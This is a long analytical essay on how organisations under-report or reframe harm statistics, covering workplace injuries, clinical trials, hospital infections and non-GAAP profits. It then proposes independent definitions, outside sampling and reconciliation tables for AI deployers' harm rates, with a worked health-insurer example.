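For most of the twentieth century, the United States had no uniform count of workplace injuries. State laws differed, and employers reported to the federal government voluntarily. Railroads, by contrast, had to report injuries to a federal commission or risk fines. But even their reports were not entirely trustworthy, according to a history by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the federal agency that compiles injury figures.

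The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 required most private employers to keep records and led to a legal definition of a recordable injury, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General recording criteria*, an employer must record a work-related injury or illness that results in death, days away from work, restricted work, a job transfer, loss of consciousness, or medical treatment beyond first aid. It must also record a few serious diagnoses, such as cancer or a broken bone, even if the worker gets no treatment and misses no work.

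An employer could easily stretch the term "first aid", so the regulation lists every treatment that counts as first aid, 14 in all. Any other treatment makes the injury recordable.

| First aid | Medical treatment |
|---|---|
| Butterfly bandage | Stitches or staples |
| Non-prescription drug at its usual strength | The same drug at prescription strength |
| Elastic wrap | Brace with rigid supports |
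| Massage | Physical therapy |
| Tetanus shot | Hepatitis B vaccine |

Whether an employer must record an injury does not depend on whether a doctor or a colleague applies the bandage. If a doctor recommends stitches and the worker refuses them, the employer must still record the injury. But the employer fills in the injury log, and if two doctors disagree about whether the worker needs time off, the employer may decide whose opinion is more authoritative.

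#### How many injuries employers report

Researchers can check the logs against records that employers don't control. *An update on SOII undercount research activities* (Gunter, 2016) describes how Washington State compared the national injury survey, which is based on employers' logs, with workers' compensation claims. Only about 70% of the eligible claims from 2002 to 2011 appeared in the survey.

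Interviewers then asked 103 workplaces about 171 missing claims. The log was wrong in 78 cases, and in another 25 the employer had made a mistake in the survey. Only 60 cases came from differences between the two systems, such as an injury that qualified for compensation but not for the log. The interviews were not a representative sample, but they suggest that employers often misapply a definition even when someone else has written it.

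Since 2015, Michigan employers have had to tell the state within 24 hours if a worker is hospitalized overnight because of an acute injury or illness at work. *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization* (Reilly, Wang and Rosenman, 2022) compared employers' reports with hospital records for 2016 to 2018. The two sources together contained 2,887 workers, and employers had reported 1,260 of them, or 43.6%. The reported share rose from 42% to 45% over the three years, a change small enough to be due to chance.

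The true share may be lower still, because the 2,887 leaves out workers who were in neither source. Employers had reported only 611 of the 2,238 workers on the hospitals' list, or 27%. With the two-list method used for estimating unseen incidents, the total would be

1,260 × 2,238 / 611 ≈ 4,600

This figure is rough because it assumes independent lists and perfect matching. Concealment is probably not the only reason for the missing reports. Many employers seem to have misunderstood the rule, since they also sent in 257 cases that did not qualify, such as heart attacks and emergency visits without an overnight stay.

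#### How employers keep injuries off the log

When a definition is precise, employers also know exactly what to avoid. For *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009), GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, surveyed doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who specialize in occupational health. More than a third said that employers or workers had pressed them to undertreat an injury so that it would not be recordable. The distinctions can be fine. In an example from ACOEM, a professional body for occupational doctors, a lidocaine injection makes an injury recordable if it is given to relieve pain, but may not if it is given to help the doctor examine a wound.

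Employers can also change the category of an injury by giving the worker lighter duties instead of time off. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, cases with only restricted duties or a job transfer rose from 21% of the more serious injuries in 1992 to 41% in 2011. Light duty may help people recover, and researchers disagree about whether these injuries are milder or employers manage them differently. But the national survey has traditionally collected details only on injuries that led to days off, so the shift left less information about how workers were getting hurt.

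Employers report fewer injuries when a low number benefits them. In late 1981, inspectors in some states and industries began checking a plant's own injury records to decide whether to inspect it. Ruser and Smith (1988), in *The Effect of OSHA Records-Check Inspections on Reported Occupational Injuries in Manufacturing*, compared 3,059 uninspected plants before and after the change. Reported injury rates at plants where the policy could apply fell by an estimated 5% to 14% relative to the others. Since the policy did nothing to make those plants safer, under-reporting is the most likely explanation.

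At the time of GAO's report, OSHA audited the logs of only about 250 of 130,000 worksites in dangerous industries each year, or about one in 520. The auditors came about two years after the injuries and did not routinely interview workers. Reilly and colleagues note that when OSHA ran a more intensive programme from 2009 to 2012, it found record-keeping violations at about half of the employers.

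Employers with ten or fewer workers, and those in industries with historically low injury rates, are generally exempt from keeping the log. GAO put the exempt share at 83% of employers, although the rest employed nearly half of the workers OSHA covers.

*Occupational injury and illness* (Wiatrowski, 2004) explains that OSHA's 2002 change to the definition of a recordable case altered the national figures and made the old and new series hard to compare. Officials often cited the long decline in reported injuries as evidence that OSHA's programmes worked, but GAO noted that the death rate had stayed roughly constant since 2002 while the reported injury rate kept falling. Deaths are much harder to leave out of the records, so this is a reason to doubt the size of the improvement, though employers may have prevented more sprains than deaths. Reclassifying a sample of old cases under the new rules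 would have shown how much of the fall came from the change in definition.

OSHA has also changed its position on collecting the individual records that outsiders would need. In 2019, it dropped a requirement for some employers to submit them. Its *Improve Tracking of Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2023) then introduced a new requirement for workplaces with at least 100 employees in certain industries. In November 2026, the Labor Department's inspector general was still reporting missing employer data, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (2026).

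### Clinical trials

A clinical trial usually measures many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks and days in hospital. If researchers choose which ones to emphasize after seeing the results, they can make a useless drug look effective. Suppose a drug does nothing, and a trial tests 12 unrelated outcomes with a 5% chance of a false positive on each. The chance of at least one false positive is

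1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

The United States and many other countries require researchers to register a clinical trial's outcomes publicly before it starts. The researchers still choose the outcomes, but they must do so before they know which ones will favour the drug being tested. Under CONSORT, a set of reporting guidelines that hundreds of journals endorse, they may change the outcomes later if they disclose and explain the change in the published article.

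*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) tested whether five leading medical journals followed these guidelines. It compared the outcomes reported in all 67 trials that the journals published over six weeks in 2015 with the outcomes the researchers had originally planned.

| What counts as misreporting | Result |
|---|---|
| A trial with any discrepancy that breached the guidelines | 58 of 67 (87%) |
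| A trial that left out at least one planned main outcome | 13 of 67 (19%) |
| A planned main outcome not reported as a main outcome | 23 of 97 (24%) |
| A planned secondary outcome not reported at all | 367 of 818 (45%) |

The articles also contained 365 new outcomes that the trials' researchers had not declared as new. The 87% figure covers trials with any rule-based error, including those whose only fault was to add or omit a minor outcome. Goldacre and colleagues deliberately did not judge whether any of the changes could harm patients. An earlier review they cite found that a median of 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a main outcome. The discrepancy favoured statistically significant results in half of the trials where researchers had examined its effect.

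Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, but the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. Both said they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, although the articles in the study added an average of 5.4 unplanned ones. The *New England Journal of Medicine* also said that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, a comparison that took the COMPare team one to seven hours per trial.

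The editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine* made the better argument that planned outcomes sometimes turn out to be badly chosen, and wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". Researchers do need to be able to correct a poor plan, and the guidelines already allow this if the article discloses the change. But only about one in seven of the new outcomes came with such a disclosure. Goldacre and colleagues added two outcomes to their own study after it began, and disclosed this in the article.

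COMPare shows that registration makes switching detectable, because nobody could have identified the 365 additions without a dated list of planned outcomes. These lists were sometimes poor. For one trial, the team found three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period. COMPare had no comparison group of unregistered trials, so it can't show how much switching registration prevented.

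#### Committees that judge outcomes

Even when a trial defines its outcomes in advance, someone has to decide whether a particular patient had a heart attack. Many large trials give this job to an endpoint adjudication committee, a panel of doctors who review the medical records, usually without knowing which treatment the patient received. This is independent adjudication if the panel does not answer to the drug's maker.

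Whether a committee changes the result depends on the kind of mistakes the patients' own doctors make. Suppose a trial has two groups of equal size, with 100 real heart attacks among patients on a placebo and 80 among those on the drug.

| Mistakes by the patients' doctors | Placebo group | Drug group | Apparent benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80 | 20% |
| Miss a tenth of heart attacks in both groups | 90 | 72 | 20% |
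| Wrongly diagnose 50 extra in each group | 150 | 130 | 13% |
| Dismiss 20 real ones in the drug group only | 100 | 60 | 40% |

In the second row, a committee would improve the counts but not change the estimated benefit. It could correct the third row by rejecting the false diagnoses. It could correct the last row only if it also reviewed cases that the doctors had dismissed. Many committees see only the events that doctors refer to them. Adjudication should therefore help most when diagnosing the outcome takes judgment and the doctors know who is taking the drug. If the outcome is death from any cause, a committee has almost nothing to decide.

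### Hospital infections

A central line is a tube that doctors place in a large vein to give drugs or fluids. Bacteria can enter the blood through it, but they can also spread there from an infection in the lungs, bladder or abdomen. If each hospital let its own doctors judge the source, one hospital could report fewer line infections than another just because its doctors blamed pneumonia more often.

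US hospitals therefore use definitions from the National Healthcare Safety Network, run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Roughly, a bloodstream infection counts as a line infection if it appears on or after the third day in hospital, the patient has had a central line for more than two days, and no other infection meets the network's criteria for being the source. Hospital staff called infection preventionists apply these rules. *Classifying pediatric central line-associated bloodstream infections* (Monteon, Harik and colleagues, 2025) credits the shared definition with making hospitals comparable.

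In *A comparison of National Healthcare Safety Network surveillance definitions to physician review*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2023) checked how well the definition matched doctors' opinions. Infection specialists at one hospital independently reviewed the records of 147 bloodstream infections in patients with central lines.

| | Doctors blamed the line | Doctors did not blame the line | Total |
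|---|---|---|---|
| Counted under the national definition | 50 | 13 | 63 |
| Not counted | 20 | 64 | 84 |
| Total | 70 | 77 | 147 |

The two totals, 63 and 70, are close, but the methods gave different results for 33 infections, or 22% of the sample. Most of these differences cancelled out in the totals, so a hospital could have a reasonable overall rate while overlooking 20 of the 70 infections that its doctors would have tried to learn from. The first two reviewers agreed with each other on 94% of cases, so disagreement between doctors does not fully explain the differences. But all the reviewers worked at the hospital, so the study does not show what outside reviewers would have found.

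People applying the same definition sometimes disagree about which cases count. In *Implementing and validating a home-infusion central-line–associated bloodstream infection surveillance definition*, staff at agencies that treat patients at home agreed with a separate reviewer in 86% to 92% of cases, depending on the version of the definition (Cohen's kappa 0.66 to 0.72). *Strategies to prevent central line-associated bloodstream infections in acute-care hospitals* (2022), a national guidance document, warns that agreement between reviewers is lower than expected, which may make public figures less reliable.

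#### What happens when payment depends on the rate

Disagreement matters more when money is at stake. DiBiase, Teal and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing an Internal CLABSI Validation Program*, note that the infection figures are also used for value-based purchasing, which bases hospitals' payments partly on measured quality. This gives hospitals a reason to prevent infections, but also to decide doubtful cases in their own favour.

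If the hospital that Kim and colleagues studied had found a way to exclude the 13 infections that its doctors did not blame on the line, its count would have fallen from 63 to 50, or by 21%, without preventing any infections. Each exclusion would have been medically defensible. If it had also added the 20 infections that the definition missed, the count would have been 70. Nothing suggests that the hospital manipulated its figures.

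A fall in the rate after payments begin is therefore weak evidence of fewer infections unless someone also reviews the cases that hospitals did not count. DiBiase and colleagues tried a version of this review at their own hospitals, randomly selecting 16 positive blood cultures each quarter and assigning each to two infection preventionists. This method can find inconsistencies with little effort, but a check by the hospital's own staff can't remove a shared incentive to keep the rate low.

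Monteon and colleagues write that hospitals also focus prevention on infections that meet the national definition, which leaves fewer resources for other bloodstream infections. Kim and colleagues describe a proposed new measure that would cover all bloodstream infections acquired in hospital, whether or not the patient had a central line. Nobody would then need to decide which infections the line had caused, but the count would include more infections that the hospital could not have prevented.

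### Company profits

Listed US companies have to publish accounts that follow generally accepted accounting principles, or GAAP. Many also publish their own measures, such as "adjusted" profits that leave out certain costs. These can help a company that has just paid to close a factory show how the rest of its business is doing. But a company can also report an adjusted profit despite a GAAP loss by choosing which costs to leave out.

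In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to address the problem. The SEC could have banned such measures. Instead, in SEC's *Conditions for Use of Non-GAAP Financial Measures*, it adopted Regulation G, which lets companies define their own measures but requires them to publish the most directly comparable GAAP figure as well. They must also provide a reconciliation, which lists the differences between the two. A hypothetical company's might look like this:

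| | $ million |
|---|---|
| Loss under GAAP | −20 |
| Add back the cost of closing a factory | +50 |
| Add back the cost of paying staff in shares | +30 |
| "Adjusted profit" | 60 |

An investor may accept that the factory closure was a one-off but consider share-based pay an ordinary cost of doing business. She can leave out the second adjustment and get a profit of $30 million without persuading the company to change its definition or asking it for more data.

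The rules are stricter for documents that companies file with the SEC, according to Perkins Coie's *SEC Issues Final Rules Governing Non-GAAP Financial Information* (2003). In these filings, the GAAP figure must be at least as prominent as the company's own, according to a guide to the rules by Glover, Goodman and colleagues. A company therefore can't put its adjusted profit in the headline and the GAAP loss in a footnote.

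A company can follow these rules and still mislead people. It might call restructuring costs exceptional even though it has them every year, or change its adjustments from year to year so that profits seem to grow. Someone who compares several years of reconciliations can spot both tricks, but many investors will read only the headline figure. Reconciliation therefore makes a company's choices visible, but it is much less clear that it makes those choices more honest.

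Reconciliation also depends on a standard measure. GAAP existed long before Regulation G, and outside auditors check companies' accounts against it. Without such a standard, a company could only reconcile one of its own definitions with another.

### Design features that recur

Six features recur across the four fields, though none of the fields uses all of them.

| Feature | Evidence | Main weakness |
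|---|---|---|
| Someone else writes the definition | Shared definitions made national injury figures and comparisons between hospitals possible | About 30% of eligible injury claims in Washington were still missing from the survey |
| Someone else classifies or reports the cases | Michigan hospitals identified 1,627 injured workers whom employers had not reported | Independent reviewers also make mistakes and disagree |
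| Advance registration | COMPare used planned outcomes to find 365 undeclared additions | Researchers can still switch outcomes if journals don't check |
| Reconciliation | Mainly arithmetic, since readers can reverse each adjustment | It requires a standard measure and readers who use it |
| Restatement | Mainly arithmetic, though the 2002 change in injury rules shows the cost of going without | Old records may lack the necessary details |
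| Penalties | Mixed | They can encourage under-reporting |

The best evidence supports using a second source of cases that the reporting party doesn't control. Michigan's hospitals didn't need to interpret the employers' logs because they had their own records of the same injuries. Good evidence also shows that advance registration exposes changes. Neither finding proves that these features make the reporting party more honest. Michigan employers' compliance barely improved in three years, and most of the trials in COMPare broke the guidelines despite registration.

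The heart attack example offers only a plausible argument for having committees judge outcomes without knowing which treatment each patient received. How much a committee changes the result depends on the kind of mistakes the patients' own doctors make, so the benefit will vary from trial to trial.

Penalties can make reporting more or less accurate, depending on what triggers them. If a high injury rate brings an inspection or a lower payment, the reporting party gains by leaving cases out, as Ruser and Smith's results suggest. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2017) keeps its data collection separate from OSHA's enforcement so that employers can answer its survey without fear of punishment. A penalty for false records gives employers the opposite incentive, but only if they expect someone to check. If an employer saves $1,000 by hiding an injury and has a one in 520 chance of getting caught,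 the fine would have to exceed $520,000 to deter the employer on financial grounds alone.

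## Independent definitions for AI harm statistics

A company that publishes an adjusted profit must reconcile it with a figure that someone else defined, but AI deployers have no such figure for their harm statistics. The closest equivalent, the EU's standard templates for content moderation, covers one industry and lets each platform decide what counts as a violation. However, several organizations have written parts of a shared definition, and a US court order now sets a definition for one kind of error.

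### What already exists

The OECD has produced a common form for describing incidents. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, collected 88 criteria from four sources, including the AI Incident Database and a portal for product recalls. They kept 29 criteria that either appeared in at least three of the sources or added essential details. Only seven of these are mandatory. The framework also covers hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm), so people can use it to report many of the near misses that the OECD's definition of an incident leaves out.

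The OECD's *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents*, an entry in its list of AI policies, describes the framework as non-binding. Officials from the European Commission and the US government helped lead the expert group behind it, and companies, trade unions and civil society groups contributed. A shared form makes individual reports easier to compare, but it doesn't make the counts comparable. If one company fills in the form after every complaint and another only after a death, the company that reports more carefully will look more dangerous.

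The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has more legal weight, although signing it is voluntary. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies, researchers and civil society. A company that signs can use the code to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act, including the duty to report serious incidents, while other companies have to show this another way. Sidhu and colleagues also cite the code in support of a guideline that companies should look for incidents in user reports, news coverage and published research as well as their own logs. But the Act still defines a serious incident, and the company is the first to decide whether an event meets that definition.

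International standards are less advanced. A presentation from NIST, the US measurement and standards agency, describes ISO/IEC 25870, a project on what data an AI incident report should contain. The project has compared existing rules and forms for software vulnerabilities, drug side effects, medical devices and unsafe consumer products, as well as the EU AI Act and California's SB 53. NIST also plans its own recommendations on misuse and malfunctions. Its list of malfunctions includes chatbots that encourage delusions or self-harm, and SB 53 leaves out most such cases. However, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes incident reporting as a formal notification to a government body about a "qualifying" event, so the count will depend on who decides what qualifies.

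The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. Once the European Commission formally accepts a standard, the law presumes that a company following it meets the requirements the standard covers. The committee members who write the standards therefore have considerable influence over what the law means in practice, and many of them work for companies the law regulates.

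MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, publishes a safety test for chatbots called AILuminate. It sorts harmful requests into 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, hate, and suicide and self-harm, with written rules on which answers are acceptable. Automated graders apply the rules, and MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret so developers can't train their models on them. MLCommons tests every model the same way, so the results are much easier to compare than the refusal rates in companies' own system cards. But AILuminate still counts rule-based errors, using MLCommons' rules instead of the developer's, and it doesn't measure what happened to real users.

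Outside evaluators such as Transluce write their own definitions and classify the answers themselves. They have the most freedom to choose a broad definition of harm, but they usually test simulated conversations and often need the company's permission to get better data.

| | Who writes the definition | Who classifies cases | Who sees the data | Who pays | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD framework | OECD staff, advised by governments, companies and civil society | Whoever files the report | Depends on the country | Governments fund the OECD | No |
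| EU code of practice | EU lawmakers define a serious incident; experts wrote the procedures | The company | The company and the AI Office | The company pays for its own monitoring | Voluntary, but linked to a legal duty |
| ISO and European standards | Expert committees, with many members from industry | Usually the company | Depends on the law or contract | Mostly the experts' employers | Only if a law or contract requires it |
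| AILuminate | MLCommons | MLCommons' automated graders | MLCommons; the public sees the grades | MLCommons' members and supporters | No |
| Outside evaluators | The evaluator | The evaluator | Varies; Transluce published its transcripts | Donors, governments or AI companies | No |

None of these arrangements gives an independent classifier a sample of what happened to real users.

### The Meta consent judgment

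The consent judgment that settled most states' claims against Meta is stricter, though it covers a narrower question. A federal judge entered it on 26 August 2026, and it imposes a decade of obligations, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release*. Among other things, Meta must distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults. The judgment defines a "U18 False Positive Rate" for its age checks, which is essentially

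minors classified as adults / all minors checked

A commercial age-checking tool can treat up to 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds and up to 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds as adults and still comply.

Meta can also use its own methods. The digital rights group EFF (2026) speculates that Meta might classify people as adults if their Facebook accounts are more than 18 years old. EFF adds that Meta could rely on such a method only if the method met the settlement's accuracy standards.

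The judgment blocks several ways Meta could make the rate look better. Separate limits for each age group prevent Meta from hiding a bad result in an average. If a tool wrongly passed 12% of the older group and 1% of the younger, the average for two groups of equal size would be 6.5%, but the tool would still fail. Meta must also test in real-world conditions, so it can't rely on well-lit studio photographs. If Meta runs the tests itself, a third party must confirm the results.

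The mix of ages within each group still affects the error rate. Suppose a tool mistakes 0.5% of 13-year-olds, 2% of 14-year-olds and 6% of 15-year-olds for adults. In a test with equal numbers of each age, the rate is 2.8% and the tool passes. If 50% of Instagram users in this group are 15, 30% are 14 and 20% are 13, the rate among them is 3.7%. The third party would need to check that the test sample has the same mix of ages as the users.

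Sample size matters too. If a tool misclassifies six of 200 teenagers, its measured error rate is 3%, but the true rate could be from about 1% to 6%.

#### What the rate leaves out

The rate excludes circumvention. Suppose 1,000 people aged 13 to 15 try to open adult accounts. The tool mistakes 25 of them for adults, and another 150 get through by using an older sibling's identity document. The official rate is at most about 2.9%, within the limit, but 17.5% of the teenagers have adult accounts. The exclusion is defensible because a company can't fully control what families do at home, and a tool's developer needs to know how often the tool itself fails. But a parent who wants to know how many teenagers get past the checks needs the second number, and Meta could publish both.

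The rate also leaves out adults the tool misclassifies as minors. A tool that classified everyone as a child would have a perfect score, although Meta has a commercial reason not to use such a tool.

According to ComplexDiscovery, Meta sets its own enforcement targets for children under 13. Fortune (2026) reports that when Meta removes an account because the user is under 13, it must also check the ages of that user's friends. These checks should help Meta find more young children, but they don't estimate how many remain.

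#### Who can see the results

Meta and a committee of up to six attorney general offices must agree on an independent auditor. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) report in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that the auditor will have access to staff, systems, raw data and internal documents, and can take concerns directly to the committee. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise non-binding.

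This is much better access than most outside researchers get, but the public may not benefit from it. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. If so, parents will have to trust the states to notice a misleading figure and act on it.

The judgment also lets Meta rename its reporting categories. Renaming a category does no harm if its contents stay the same, but outsiders who can't see the underlying cases will struggle to tell whether the contents have changed. Outsiders had this problem when Instagram merged and renamed categories in its European reports.

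The limits on age checks also don't cover how many teenagers see bullying or self-harm content, which Meta's internal surveys measured. The auditor can access material needed to evaluate whether Meta has carried out the agreed terms. That could include a user survey, but an auditor could test an age check thoroughly without looking at a survey. Even if the auditor read the surveys, confidentiality could keep the results from the public.

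New Mexico did not join the settlement. Its attorney general objects more broadly that the agreement omits child protections his state had already won at trial (Gioino, 2026, *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*).

### Proposals for incident reporting

The judgment deals with an error that Meta can test for. For failures that nobody planned to test, most proposals rely on incident reports.

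CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has proposed a hybrid reporting system with three channels. Companies would have to report certain incidents, other individuals and groups could report voluntarily, and the public, journalists and watchdogs would have their own channel. Reports would follow a standard classification and go to a body independent of the company. A separate agency would investigate significant incidents. CSET argues for combining the channels partly because voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare.

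For harm statistics, the main advantage of reports from the public is that they would form a second list that the company does not control. Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, propose that mandatory reports include the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, and who was affected. They would also require reports of near misses.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws on nine safety-critical industries in the United States and finds that one system rarely serves two purposes well. A system for learning from mistakes works best if people can report without fear of punishment, while a system for holding companies accountable needs penalties. The best-known learning system covers aviation and has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs it because NASA does not regulate airlines. A similar scheme for railways attracted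 only 23 of about 800 companies.

The number of voluntary reports depends on how willing people are to report, so it is not a harm statistic. A regulator that wants a rate needs mandatory reports or a random sample. Near misses are still worth collecting because people can learn from them. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm, so a rule covering only major harm would have missed almost all the incidents the hospital could have learned from.

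Sidhu and colleagues focus on the records that companies keep before they report anything. They surveyed the published policies of 11 AI developers and found that about half described a dedicated process for responding to and investigating incidents. They propose that companies record how many false alarms their monitoring produces and how many incidents it misses, and log every change to its settings. Their proposal would let companies filter alerts to reduce the workload, as long as the filters never hide severe ones. These rules would expose hidden definitions like the one in Bluesky's software settings.

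They also provide a reporting template. Reporters describe what the system did before explaining why, which makes it harder to dismiss an event by blaming the user. They must mark facts such as dates and the number of people affected as known, estimated or unknown. The template also covers harm to non-users, such as a pedestrian hit by a robotaxi or someone a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime, whereas the European Commission's template focuses on users.

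The template has no field for how often people used the system, so even a complete set of forms would not produce a rate. It also misses events for which a company decided not to fill in a form.

### A minimum standard for harm rates

A standard for published harm rates could fill these gaps with seven clauses. Most have a precedent in AI or another field, but nobody has tested them together.

| Clause | Evasion it blocks |
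|---|---|
| Count what happened to people, using categories written by an outside body | Counting only breaches of the deployer's own policy |
| Use severity thresholds that the deployer can't change | Raising the threshold after a bad year |
| State the denominator, and include only uses that could have led to the harm | Diluting the rate with uses that carry no risk |
| List every exclusion and the number of cases it removes | Quietly treating awkward cases as out of scope |
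| Let outsiders classify a random sample, including cases the deployer marked as correct | Deciding doubtful cases in the deployer's favour, or treating silence as success |
| Recalculate at least one earlier period after any change | Presenting a new definition as an improvement |
| Publish a table that reconciles the deployer's own figure with the standard one | Giving a narrow figure a broad name |

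*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a study of an exclusion in US state laws that require companies to disclose data breaches. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches in which thieves had also stolen the encryption key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches, which suggests that the exemption had weakened companies' incentive to protect data. The loophole would have been easier to notice if companies had been required to publish the number of breaches they excluded.

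A deployer could immediately start following the clauses on stating a denominator, listing exclusions and recalculating old figures, because they require only its own records. Outside classification costs more, but without it a deployer could satisfy the other clauses while still recording harmful decisions as correct.

The deployer should pay for the classification without choosing who does it. An outside body could collect the money, select the graders and set the sample size. This would avoid the weakness in the Digital Services Act, under which companies select their own auditors.

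### One report before and after

Suppose a health insurer uses an AI system to decide whether to pay for treatment. Its annual report for 2026 says:

> Our AI handled 2 million requests with an error rate of just 0.05%, half the rate in 2025.

The insurer counted 1,000 errors. It defines an error as a refusal that broke its own coverage policy, involved treatment costing at least $1,000, and went out without an employee's signature. In 2025, the cost threshold was $500. Of the 2 million requests, 1.5 million were routine prescription renewals that the system always approves.

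Under the standard, a failure is any case in which the system's decision causes a patient to go without necessary treatment or wait more than 14 days for it. Outside doctors judge which treatment was necessary. The denominator excludes the renewals because the system could not have refused them, which leaves 500,000 requests.

The insurer's records contain another 4,000 harmful cases that it excluded. It marked the remaining 495,000 requests as correct. The doctors review a random 3,000 of these and find that 60, or 2%, were harmful, which implies about 9,900 harmful cases among the 495,000. Of the 60 cases, 20 broke the insurer's policy and 40 followed it.

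| Reconciliation | Cases |
|---|---|
| Errors in the insurer's report | 1,000 |
| Add errors on treatment costing less than $1,000 | 1,500 |
| Add refusals that an employee signed | 1,500 |
| Add waits of more than 14 days | 1,000 |
| Add policy breaches the insurer missed (estimate) | 3,300 |
| Add harmful decisions that followed the policy (estimate) | 6,600 |
| **Failures under the standard** | **14,900** |

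Each case appears in only one row. The new report might read:

> Our AI decided 500,000 requests that it could have refused. About 3.0% of its decisions left a patient without necessary treatment or waiting more than 14 days for it (95% interval: 2.5% to 3.5%). Under our previous definition, errors fell by 5% from 2025.

The failure rate is about 60 times the one in the original report, because the count of failures is about 15 times as large and the denominator is about a quarter of the size. Almost all of the apparent halving of errors since 2025 came from the new threshold. With the old $500 threshold, the insurer would have reported 1,900 errors in 2026, compared with 2,000 in 2025. The insurer can't tell whether the 3.0% rate is higher or lower than in 2025 unless doctors also review a sample from that year.

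The insurer might object that its customers agreed to the coverage policy, so refusals that followed it are not the system's fault. A reader who accepts this can remove the last 6,600 cases in the table and get a rate of 1.7%, but someone choosing an insurer would probably want to keep them. The insurer can explain its view in the same report.

### Objections to an outside standard

Companies may gain control of the body that writes the definition, because they have the most technical knowledge and can afford to send people to every meeting. Opponents of SB 53 succeeded in narrowing its definition of an incident. An independent standard could then be worse than none, because it would give a narrow definition official approval. Giving seats to patients, drivers and other affected people would help, as would publishing drafts and the comments on them. The reconciliation table is also a safeguard,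 because if deployers have to publish the number of cases in each category, readers can calculate a rate using a different definition.

AI systems change faster than committees can revise a standard. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a classification based on the technology of a decade ago would now put most incidents under "other". Categories based on what happened to people should last longer, since a wrongly refused operation is the same harm whatever software refused it. New kinds of harm will still appear, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. The standard could have a provisional category for these and a fixed date for revisions. Deployers could then report under both the old and new versions for a year, which would cost more but keep the figures comparable over time.

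**Cost.** If each of the 3,000 reviews took 20 minutes, the insurer would need 1,000 hours of doctors' time. At an assumed $200 an hour, that would cost $200,000, or 10 cents per request. A small clinic has far fewer requests to spread the cost over. Reviewing a sample of 300 would cost it $20,000, and if six of those cases were harmful, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 4%.

Small deployers usually buy their systems from a vendor, so pooling their cases would be more sensible. If ten clinics using the same system each contributed 300 cases, the combined sample would be as large as the insurer's, and the vendor could pay for it. The result would describe the system's average performance and could miss a clinic that used the system badly. Exempting small deployers would be simpler, but, as with workplace injuries, it could remove most organizations from the figures.

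**Privacy.** Counting outcomes means finding out what happened to people, which can be more intrusive than checking whether a decision followed a policy. Removing names is not enough. Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes identify people from supposedly anonymous records, but they also acknowledge that collecting less data makes incidents harder to trace. Having the graders work on the deployer's computers would reduce the risk, but for chatbot conversations about suicide, even that may be too intrusive without the user's consent. In that case a voluntary survey would be better, even though the people who respond may not be typical.

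Statistical agencies often withhold small counts to protect individuals, and deployers could misuse this practice. If a deployer could withhold any count below 10 and divided its failures among 24 categories, it could hide up to 216 cases. Deployers should therefore have to publish the overall total even when they withhold some category counts.

Deployers could game a fixed threshold, as some employers do with injury logs. The insurer could approve treatment on day 14 whenever a case was about to count as a failure. Patients who would otherwise have waited longer would benefit. But the insurer might also delay urgent requests that it used to approve in three days, since a 14-day wait would no longer affect its figures.

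This kind of gaming can show up in the timing of approvals. If about 40 approvals a day normally arrive in the second week but 400 arrive on day 14, the threshold is probably affecting decisions. The standard could require deployers to publish waiting times in bands, such as 0 to 3 days, 4 to 7 and 8 to 14, so that a shift towards longer waits would be visible even if none crossed the limit. Graders could also examine some cases just below the threshold, chosen by the outside body after the year has ended.
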